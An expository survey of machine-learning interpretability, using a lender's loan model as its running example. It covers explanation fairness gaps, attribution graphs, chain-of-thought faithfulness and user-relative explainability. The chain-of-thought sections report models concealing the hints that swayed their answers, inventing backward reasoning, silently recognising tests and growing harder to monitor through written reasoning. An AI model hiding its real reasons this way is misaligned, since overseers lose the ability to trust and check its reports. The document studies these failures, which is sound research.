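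They also tried changing the model being explained. Training the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more equally cut the tree's average difference in agreement from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the AUROC gap didn't shrink (it was 5.8 points before and 7.0 after). Pushing the network close to equal pass rates would have made it predict a pass for over 99% of students, making it easy to explain equally well for every group but of little use.

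These mixed results make sense if the cause often lies in the data. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used simulations that controlled the differences between groups. Gaps in fidelity grew when the groups had different distributions of features, when the same features predicted different outcomes in each group, and when the model lacked a relevant feature. The effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. If a lender's model leaves out a feature that matters mainly for self-employed people, better explanation software may not close the gap in fidelity.

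Such gaps may lead to worse decisions, though this is less clear. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees a prediction of whether each applicant will pass the bar exam and an explanation of that prediction. Average fidelity was 85%, and they varied how far fidelity for one sex fell below that average, from 0 to 15 points. Larger gaps produced larger differences in how often the officer decided correctly. They estimate that, with 60,000 applicants a year, unequal explanations would cause over 200 wrong decisions, or about one in 300.

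The simulation takes its figures for how explanations affect an officer's accuracy from a study of a different task. It shows how large the harm could be if admissions officers respond to bad explanations as the people in that study did. It doesn't test whether they do, and Balagopalan and colleagues say that real user studies are necessary.

### Later measurements, mostly on text

The 2022 studies used tables of data and small models. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in text. They explained the outputs of five language models, all small by current standards, with six methods that score the importance of each word. They then used seven measures to assess the explanations' faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female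 inputs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally considered a small effect, in 54.8% of combinations.

Many of the comparisons use pairs of sentences that are identical except for words such as "he" and "she", so differences in topic or length can't explain the gaps. Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch only on these balanced pairs, and more than 80% of the runs still showed a significant gap. They conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the gaps.

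This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because the models' task was to identify the gender in the sentence, so every comparison between men and women also compared the two possible answers. A model might learn to answer "male" unless the sentence contains a female word. Deleting "she" would then change its answer, but deleting "he" wouldn't, so on a test that deletes important words, even perfect explanations would score differently for male and female sentences.

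Gender gaps were less frequent in a text version of the US defendant data, where the task was to predict reoffending. Significant differences appeared in 63% of runs on the two faithfulness measures that delete whole words, and in fewer than 40% on two measures that only weaken the words.

There is better evidence that the choice of method matters. With RoBERTa, the largest of the five models, four gradient-based methods rarely gave explanations of unequal complexity for the paired sentences, while LIME and SHAP almost always did. The model and sentences were the same, so the difference must come from the methods. A lender could choose between explanation tools in the same way, by running each on the same model and applicants.

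Which group gets the worse explanations varies between studies. A review, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes a study of healthcare predictions in which SHAP and LIME were less faithful and less stable for minority patients, and a study of image classifiers in which the highlighted regions were less precise for men. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds differences in quality between demographic groups for explanations that large language models write themselves, although its measure of faithfulness is only a proxy based on the models' outputs.

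### When unequal explanations are accurate

It is always a defect if explanations are less faithful for one group than for another, but a difference in their length may not be. Dai and colleagues point out that a model may use more features for one group than for another. Suppose a lender judges applications from employees by income alone, and those from self-employed people by income, savings and years in business. An accurate explanation will often have to be longer for a self-employed applicant. Cutting it to one feature would make the two groups look equal by leaving out reasons that affected the decision.

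The longer explanation still gives self-employed applicants more to read and check. But the lender's rule causes this, so the remedy would be to change the rule. Dai and colleagues treat unequal stability similarly. If the model's outputs change more abruptly for one group, explanations that change abruptly for that group may describe the model correctly.

A lender can find out why explanations differ in length by comparing them with the smallest sufficient reasons for the same decisions. If the smallest reasons are also longer for self-employed people, the difference comes from the model. If they are equally short for both groups, the explanation method is adding features that the decisions don't need. This check is practical for a small tree or a scorecard, but with a large neural network the lender might not be able to tell whether the model or the method causes the difference.

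## Explaining language models one prompt at a time

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It writes a reply one token at a time. Suppose a lender gives such a model an applicant's file, along with her letter about a late payment, and asks whether to approve the loan. The input is now a prompt, which can be any text, and the model can also write reasons for its answer.

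Language models, like other large neural networks, are too big for anyone to work out an output by hand. Finding out roughly why a model gave an answer is easier, but researchers succeed with only some prompts, so on this task the models' interpretability is input-dependent.

Nobody has a global explanation of a large language model, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to list what each neuron does. What the neurons do together is also complex. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They concluded that even for fairly simple prompts, a faithful description would need an overwhelmingly large diagram of causes and effects. Most tools therefore start with one prompt and simplify the description.

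### Building a graph for one prompt

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one token of the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one. A language model has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers called MLPs, which process the information at each position. The method first replaces the MLP neurons with a much larger number of components that are easier to interpret. These components are patterns in the network's activity. They are also called features, but "internal features" is a safer name because it distinguishes them from features that are facts about an applicant.

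Each internal feature reads the network's activity at one layer and adds to the output of that MLP layer and later ones. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + a penalty for active features, summed over all layers ℓ,

where y_ℓ is the real output of MLP layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of it. The penalty keeps most internal features at zero on any given text. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them, with an average of 235 active per token.

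The result is a replacement model, and it is an imperfect imitation. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.)

Researchers then patch the replacement model for the prompt they want to explain. They add an error term wherever its activity differs from the original model's, and they copy the original's attention patterns, which determine where each position gets its information. The patched model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Error terms and attention patterns change from prompt to prompt, so each prompt needs its own patched model.

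With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each internal feature is a simple sum. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Each internal feature therefore works a little like the lender's scorecard, with a threshold as its pass mark. The graph shows the contributions as arrows that run from the tokens of the prompt, through the active features, to the output.

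The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Software removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand and label the groups.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. To test the graph, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

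This test matters because the patched model matches the original's output by construction, so a perfect match on one input proves very little, as with the explanations that Günther and colleagues found uninformative. In broader tests, the influence of one internal feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse after many layers.

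### How many prompts the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the closest thing to a coverage figure for the method, but it is rough because the researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. They add that even their successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The figure is also for experts, who usually need one or two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, so coverage for loan officers is presumably close to zero.

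The error terms also measure how much an explanation leaves out. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started at error terms, which nobody can interpret.

Explanations of some kinds of prompt fail for known reasons. When Haiku correctly picked option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that features marking B as the correct answer promoted "B". It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added attention to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

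The researchers also couldn't trace why Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling, because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The replacement model had been trained on more typical text. This is a serious weakness, since people are especially likely to want explanations for unusual inputs.

The limits don't seem to be specific to Haiku. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* (2025), a research digest, reports that the graphs replicate across several models but explain only a minority of prompts.

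### Why the graphs don't add up to a global explanation

The replacement model also has weights that are the same for every prompt. The fixed weight V(s,t) measures how strongly feature t responds to what feature s writes into the network. In principle, these weights could form a map of the whole replacement model.

In practice, millions of internal features share the same channels, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Such a weight never affects an output. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear connection to games. They then rescaled each weight by how much the two features are active together:

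E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t] × V(s,t),

where E is an average over many texts. This made many more of the connections understandable, but it hides suppression. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, and the rescaled weight is close to zero however important the connection is. Haiku has such a connection. Features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, and some of its false answers arise when a name is familiar but the model doesn't know the fact in question.

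Internal features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism without sharing any features. The fixed weights also leave out everything that passes through attention.

The approach did work for adding two numbers below 100. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the total while another works out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The fixed weights showed the same structure across all 10,000 such sums. Features for answers ending in 5, for example, receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

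This explanation is global only for a small set of inputs specified in advance. When the researchers plotted each feature's activity on every possible sum, they found that they had mislabelled several features while working only from examples of text. They could not make such a plot for loan applicants' letters, because nobody can list every letter an applicant might write.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons directly, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

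If this holds for language models generally, researchers may not need replacement models or their error terms. But a network with billions of clear neurons would still be too large to understand as a whole, like a very deep tree. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous reply, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers also wanted interpretability to help them anticipate new behaviour in unexpected situations. A label based on the texts that have activated a neuron so far may not be enough to predict such behaviour.

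Two leading teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the change of direction at Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team, whose main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are largely practical, such as the need to find out why a model has just misbehaved, so the change doesn't show that a complete explanation is impossible, but it does mean that a lender shouldn't expect one soon.

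### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike attribution graphs, a chain of thought is available for practically every prompt, and anyone who knows the language can read it. If the written steps were always the ones that produced the answer, language models would be nearly uniformly interpretable for the task of giving reasons.

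Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they look for behaviour that the written reasoning doesn't explain. One method is to add a hint to the prompt and see whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the hint. Another is to ask contradictory questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. If the model answers "yes" to both, with a different argument each time, it can't be relying only on those arguments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies on standard benchmarks without planting hints. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

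A hint in the prompt can change nearly all of a model's answers without the model mentioning it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave an odd number. When its background instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and apparently didn't replicate on the public version of the model. The sample reply was just a number, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model leaves a hint out of longer reasoning.

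No single rate would settle that question. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier measurements, describes faithfulness as depending jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One study it covers found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But that study used only one kind of hint, which tests whether a model goes along with the user's opinion, and one set of multiple-choice exam questions.

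Harder questions may well make a model's written reasoning more faithful when the prompt offers no shortcut and less faithful when it does. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps, the text has to contain some of the real work. This fits a finding in the July 2025 digest that monitoring written reasoning remains effective when a task requires multi-step reasoning. But a hard question also makes a hint more useful. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku started from a target answer and worked backwards, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it, so the calculation it wrote down wasn't how it had reached the answer.

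Which problems are hard also depends on the model. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model may be able to solve a problem without writing out the steps that last year's model needed. A lender that replaces its model would therefore have to measure faithfulness again, even if the prompts stay the same.

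### Translating internal activity into text

Lindsey thinks translating a model's internal activity into text is a more achievable goal than fully explaining its mechanisms. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitoring, but Lindsey doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two language models. The first receives h, a long list of numbers that represents the network's activity at one token, and writes a short description z. The second receives only z and produces a reconstruction of h, written ĥ(z). Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖². The fraction of variance explained reached 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the average activity scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

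These descriptions can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the reply's language well before the model used it, as if the user were not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

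However, training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, whether or not they are true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Descriptions were right about general themes more often than about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the variance explained went up.

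The method is even more local than an attribution graph, since each description covers one token at one layer. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

A simpler tool, the J++ lens, lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compute it as one linear map per layer. It can't write a sentence about the user's native language, but simple linear tools are presumably less able to produce invented details, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say of other linear methods.

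### Text that anyone can read but few can check

Anyone who has the prompt can check a description's claims about it, such as which historical source the prompt mentions. A claim about the model's internal state, such as that Opus 4.6 has recognised a test, cannot be checked this way because there is no record of the model's beliefs to compare it with.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such claims indirectly by comparing tests with real use, making test prompts more realistic, and altering the internal activity associated with being tested. The frequency with which the descriptions mentioned testing rose or fell broadly as expected. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model's own writing never mentioned it. This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative on average, but it can't show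 whether a particular sentence is true.

The researchers needed a second method to check a single claim. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. But making that graph took expertise and access to the model's internal activity, which few users have.

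A four-line scorecard is easy to read and to check, but other explanations can be easy to read and hard to check, or the reverse. The Dallas graph is hard to read, but it gives a definite prediction of what happens when someone replaces Texas with California. A description in plain English is easy to read but harder to test. When the researchers edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and fed the change back into the model, the rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

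Suppose the lender's language model writes that it refused the applicant because of two late payments. She knows this is wrong because she had only one. If it writes "one late payment", the statement is true of her, but she can't tell whether the late payment affected the decision. The lender can find out more by deleting the late payment from the file and the letter and running the model several times. If it now usually approves her, the late payment made a difference. If it still refuses her, the late payment may have been one of several reasons, each enough for a refusal, or it may have played no part.

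## Why the same explanation works for some users and not for others

Suppose a lender and a loan applicant are both told that the applicant's late payment counted against her. The lender can rerun its model without the late payment. The applicant can't, but she may know that the payment was late because of her bank's mistake. Many researchers conclude that a model's interpretability depends on who has to understand it and for what purpose.

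### The argument that interpretability is relative

*Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* calls a model interpretable if people can understand it. The people who need to understand it are its developers, those who deploy it and, most importantly, those affected by its decisions. Under this definition, if understanding a model depends on a person's knowledge, time and purpose, the same model can be interpretable to one user but not to another, or to the same user for one task but not for another.

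The second claim needs more defence, but it is plausible if understanding consists of abilities, as Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, give the example of someone who has learned from a textbook that hard disks store programs and that overheating breaks components. If this person can't work out that a computer stopped working because its disk broke, they don't understand computers, however many facts they know.

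Which abilities count as understanding depends on the purpose. In another of their examples, Mo says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill, who can repair it, were there. Mo knows as much as before, but now he needs to repair the fridge.

Following a model takes effort, so whether a user can do it depends on how much time they have. A loan officer may be able to trace a path of 12 tests with ten minutes per application, but not with 30 seconds.

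Nyrup and Robinson illustrate the role of knowledge with an imagined model that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. Its one rule is that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, a traffic planner can't connect the rule to anything. If the pixels show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, the planner can work out that roadworks on that road might make the predictions unreliable. If the pixels show a car park in another part of the city, the planner knows what the rule refers to but not why it works. Someone who knows that the car park serves a stadium might be able to explain why the rule works.

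Nyrup and Robinson therefore define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. A model is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences the purpose requires. Whoever asks whether a model is explainable sets the purpose. If a regulator asks whether refused applicants could contest their decisions, the answer depends on what the applicants would be able to do, even if most of them do not want to contest anything.

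They apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness. Its developers called it interpretable, and it is a linear function of only nine features from brain scans and clinical records. It was right for 88% of patients in outside data, and a hospital in Beijing used it every day.

The model is easy to explain to a neuroscientist doing further research, who knows the features and can compare their weights with earlier findings. The same explanation is less useful to a doctor deciding whether to use the model at a hospital with different patients. One of the model's most important predictors is activity in a brain network that also varies with depression, antidepressant use and childhood poverty. Nobody knows whether differences in these factors would make the predictions unreliable at the new hospital.

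Suppose instead that a doctor has to decide which of two patients to treat first. The model gives one a score of 18 and the other a score of 13, but only the second has a blood enzyme associated with recovery. The doctor has to know whether the enzyme is independent evidence or a product of the same brain activity that the model already measures. Anyone could calculate this model's output by hand, but the model is only partly explainable for either medical purpose. The same doctor might have both purposes, so how explainable the model is can vary even when the user stays the same.

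### Three objections

One objection is that a good explanation is a correct one, and correctness doesn't depend on who is reading. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher defend a similar view in *What is Interpretability?* (2020). In their example, a neural network classifies breast tissue in mammograms. Its output follows logically from its weights, the values in the image and the rule that it chooses the most probable class. According to a standard account in the philosophy of science, these facts therefore explain the output. Adding more weights makes the deduction longer but no less valid, so a network remains explainable however large it gets.

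This seems right for that sense of "explanation", but it doesn't undermine the argument. Erasmus and colleagues agree that understanding depends partly on the person, and that a network's engineer may understand something that a radiologist doesn't. They define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to make it more understandable. For example, if an explanation contains a variable v, someone can replace v with "radiologically white tissue". This only helps readers who didn't already know what v meant.

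An explanation's fidelity to the model doesn't depend on the reader, but fidelity alone doesn't make an explanation useful. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can fail. It can be faithful to the model but impossible for anyone to use, or it can be a user-friendly story with little connection to what the model did.

If the definition of a good explanation depends on the user, it is harder to rule out a story that suits the user but is false. Nyrup and Robinson consider a system that predicts that a patient won't recover from a coma. The patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, information about the stars counts as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people nearly always want the story to be true as well,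 and that offering relatives only a coherent story would be paternalistic.

Their reply works only if someone remembers to include truth among the purposes. A lender would be safer requiring fidelity separately, then checking which users can do their tasks with the explanations that pass. A later version of the framework moves partway towards this. Its abstract, in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026), describes explanation quality as depending on both faithfulness and how well the explanation fits people's goals, tools and circumstances.

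Another objection is that users can learn. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital that trained two nurses to monitor a model for detecting sepsis and to turn its outputs into actions for the specialists treating each patient. This supports the argument, since training only helps if understanding depends on what the user knows. But it is also a strong reason not to worry too much about differences among staff. A lender could teach 50 loan officers to use its scorecard in a day. It can't train 20,000 applicants a year who will each see one decision, however, and no course can teach doctors facts about the brain that nobody has discovered.

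One could also define interpretability for a standard competent user, such as an adult who can read a table and add four numbers. A lender could then call a scorecard interpretable without mentioning users, but changing the standard could still reverse that description.

The people who set the standard may also have themselves in mind. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) observes that many explanation methods don't describe their intended user, and are often easiest to understand for the researchers and developers who build them. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) cites research in which data scientists, despite their technical training, often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. Assuming a standard user is reasonable for trained staff who all do the same task, but not for a group that includes both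 staff and applicants.

### Delta-interpretability

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to measure how much an explanation helps a particular user in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*. Let e be the user's error rate on a task before receiving the explanation and e′ the error rate afterwards. The procedure that produced the explanation is δ-interpretable to that user if

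e′ ≤ δ × e.

Suppose a loan officer tries to predict what the lender's neural network will decide, and gets 20% of applications wrong. After studying explanations of some past decisions, the officer gets 12% of new ones wrong. The smallest δ that satisfies the condition is 12/20 = 0.6. A δ of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a δ above 1 means the officer did worse after studying them.

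In the general definition, the "user" can also be a simple model whose form is fixed. A linear model can use the information that one of its weights should be larger, but it can't use the fact that two features interact, because it has no way to represent an interaction. Similarly, people can only benefit from information in a form they can use.

The errors are averages over a chosen set of inputs. (If the task is the one that defines I(h, x, u), the error rate is 1 minus the average of I.) Choosing a narrower set gives a local version of the measure, which can differ a lot from the overall one. Suppose 80% of the applications come from employees and 20% from self-employed people:

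| Applications | Errors before | Errors after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 15% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Self-employed people | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| All | 20% | 12% | 0.6 |

The explanations taught this officer a good deal about employees and nothing about self-employed people, which the overall figure of 0.6 doesn't show.

Comparing users is also harder than it looks, because δ depends on how much each of them had left to learn:

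| Officer | Errors before | Errors after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Expert | 5% | 4% | 0.8 |
| Top expert | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |

The expert has a worse δ than the novice, but makes a fifth as many mistakes after seeing the explanations. The expert may have understood them perfectly and already known most of what was in them. If 4% of the network's decisions are unpredictable from the information the expert has, explaining the other decisions could not bring δ below 0.8. The top expert has the same δ as the novice, but the explanations prevented only one mistake per 100 applications, compared with 20 for the novice. Reports of δ should therefore include both error rates.

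In a longer version of the paper, *TIP* (2018), Dhurandhar and colleagues calculate δ for earlier experiments. In one of them, 47 students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a patient had a disease, using rules that linked symptoms to diseases. Students with an unordered set of rules got 97% right, and those with an ordered list got 82%. Dividing their error rates by 50%, the error rate expected from guessing, gives a δ of 0.06 for the set and 0.36 for the list. The 50% is an assumption, since nobody tested the students without the rules.

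In another case, an engineer at a semiconductor factory read a list of at most four rules about which wafers turned out badly. The engineer found and fixed a problem with gas flows, and the share of wafers outside specification fell from 20% to 19%. This gives a δ of 19/20 = 0.95, far worse than the students' scores. But the engineer understood the rules well enough to repair a fault, and the remaining 19% of wafers may have failed for reasons unrelated to the rules. Comparing δ between users or explanations makes sense only when the task is the same.

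A low δ also doesn't prove that the user understood anything. If the loan officer sees the network's decision next to each explanation, the officer can predict that decision perfectly by copying it. An experiment on explanations therefore needs a comparison group that sees the same decisions without the explanations.

### Ways to group users

No lender can measure δ for every person who might read an explanation, so it has to group them somehow. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, divide people by their role. The table applies their six roles to loans:

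| Role | Who has it | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender's developers or an outside firm | To improve the model |
| Operator | Staff who deal with customers | To enter the right data and pass on useful answers |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the lending rules | To make good decisions |
| Decision subject | The applicant | To know why, and how to get a lower risk score |
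| Data subject | Past applicants whose records trained the model | To know how their data affects other people |
| Examiner | Regulators and ombudsmen | To check that the lender follows the rules |

Users' aims can conflict. A lender may worry that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. The answer to a question can also depend on the model class. If a past borrower asks what would happen if the lender deleted her record, a nearest-neighbour model would change immediately, while a neural network would stay the same until the lender retrained it.

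One person can have several roles, and it isn't always clear who has which role. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed about whether the executor of a medical decision is the doctor, who recommends a treatment and is responsible for the advice, or the patient, who makes the final choice.

Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and drew a coarser division between people who build models, people who test them for weaknesses ("breakers") and people who use them ("consumers"). Much of what their interviewees described as interpretability work involved people in different roles comparing their ideas of what a model does. Explanations helped them trust each other as well as the model.

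Suresh and colleagues object that classifying users by role mixes up what they know with what they need. Doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but a doctor knows far more medicine. A person can also stay in one role for years and need different explanations as they get used to the model. A single scale from novice to expert isn't much better, because it leaves out what people know from experience.

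"Beyond Expertise and Roles" describes users' knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (experience and values). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting, such as a history of lenders refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods. Needs include seven objectives, such as contesting a decision, justifying one to someone else, or finding and fixing a model's mistakes.

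Under this scheme, the applicant whose payment was late because of her bank is a novice at machine learning, but her personal knowledge makes her the best person to find the error in her file. Researchers seem to have overlooked personal knowledge, at least of machine learning itself. Of 58 papers that Suresh and colleagues reviewed, 23 described people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning, 15 with formal knowledge, and only two with personal knowledge.

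Roles are a good way for a lender to list everyone who might be entitled to an explanation, but to predict which explanation will work, the lender needs to know what people know and what they are trying to do. A newly hired loan officer and one who used to build credit models have the same role but different knowledge. However, three kinds of knowledge in three settings and seven objectives make 63 combinations, without counting people who have several kinds of knowledge. No experiment could test them all, and most experiments compare just two groups, such as specialists and other doctors.

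### Experiments with specialists and other doctors

One of the larger experiments of this kind ran in the United States from April to September 2022, with 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays online with advice they believed came from an AI system. Researchers had prepared the advice themselves, making it correct for six X-rays and wrong for two, in random order. The type of explanation varied between physicians. Some always saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice, which the researchers called a local explanation. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison, called a global explanation.

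The comparison image is also closer to a local explanation by the usual definitions, since it explains one prediction by showing a similar example. The experiment is therefore better evidence about boxes and examples than about local and global explanations.

When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. They also spent less time on the advice when it came with boxes. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every physician saw one of the two explanations, so these figures don't show whether either was better than none.

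Which physicians benefited from the boxes depended on how confident the system claimed to be. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct diagnosis were with boxes than with comparison images, when the advice was correct:

| | Confidence of 80–94% | Confidence of 65–79% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 1.8 (not significant) | 3.1 |
| Other physicians | 5.1 | 1.1 (not significant) |

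The researchers suggest that a confident system with a precise box may especially persuade non-specialists, while specialists may be especially sceptical of an unconfident system that offers only a similar image. So whether a box or a similar image suits a user may depend on the system's confidence as well as the user's expertise.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compares AI advice with and without an explanation. As the title indicates, physicians without special expertise in the task benefited when correct advice came with an explanation. This fits the idea that people with more to learn gain more from an explanation. The finding covers only correct advice, and an explanation that persuades non-specialists could do harm when the advice is wrong.

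In a more recent lung-cancer study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten specialists and ten other doctors each assessed ten real patients, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. One task was to predict whether treatment would control the disease. Sensitivity, the share of patients with controlled disease whom doctors correctly identified, rose from 68% to 83% among the specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. Overall accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, with slightly more false positives.

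The experts started with the lower sensitivity, perhaps because they were more cautious about predicting success. The study can't show how much the explanations contributed, because doctors saw them together with the predictions. The doctors also assessed every patient twice, so they might have improved a little without either.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of whether explanations improve performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that doctors did worse. Differences between users and tasks could account for these mixed results, but the counts alone can't rule out chance, since a small study can easily miss a modest benefit.

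### Real differences and noise

In the lung-cancer study, sensitivity rose by 15 points for experts and 13 for the other doctors. That two-point gap is almost certainly too small to indicate a real difference between the groups. Before the doctors saw the model, the sensitivity for all 20 had a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the margin is larger for groups of ten.

Even much bigger studies have trouble comparing groups. Suppose a lender tests 100 new loan officers and 100 experienced ones. It gives half of each group an explanation and asks every officer to predict the model's decision on one application. If about 70% predict correctly, the margin of error is about 18 points for each group's gain from the explanation, and about 25 points for the difference between the two gains. If new officers improved by ten points and experienced officers didn't improve at all, the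 lender could not reliably tell whether the explanation helps one group more than the other.

In general, with two groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference between their gains is twice the margin on the average gain across both groups. Measuring the difference as precisely as the average therefore takes four times as many people. Asking each officer about more applications also helps, but less than adding new officers, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

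A significant benefit in one group and none in another does not show that the groups differ. The chest X-ray researchers therefore tested directly whether the effect of the explanation depended on both expertise and confidence. The p-value was 0.04 after correction for multiple tests, so the pattern deserves some weight but needs replication. It is also clearer for the non-radiologist physicians than for the radiologists, who may well have benefited from boxes at both levels of confidence.

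The groups can be less distinct than their names suggest. Of the 220 physicians, 166 were residents, who are still training in their specialty. Even if all 88 non-radiologists were residents, at least 78 of the 132 radiologists were too. Experienced radiologists might respond differently.

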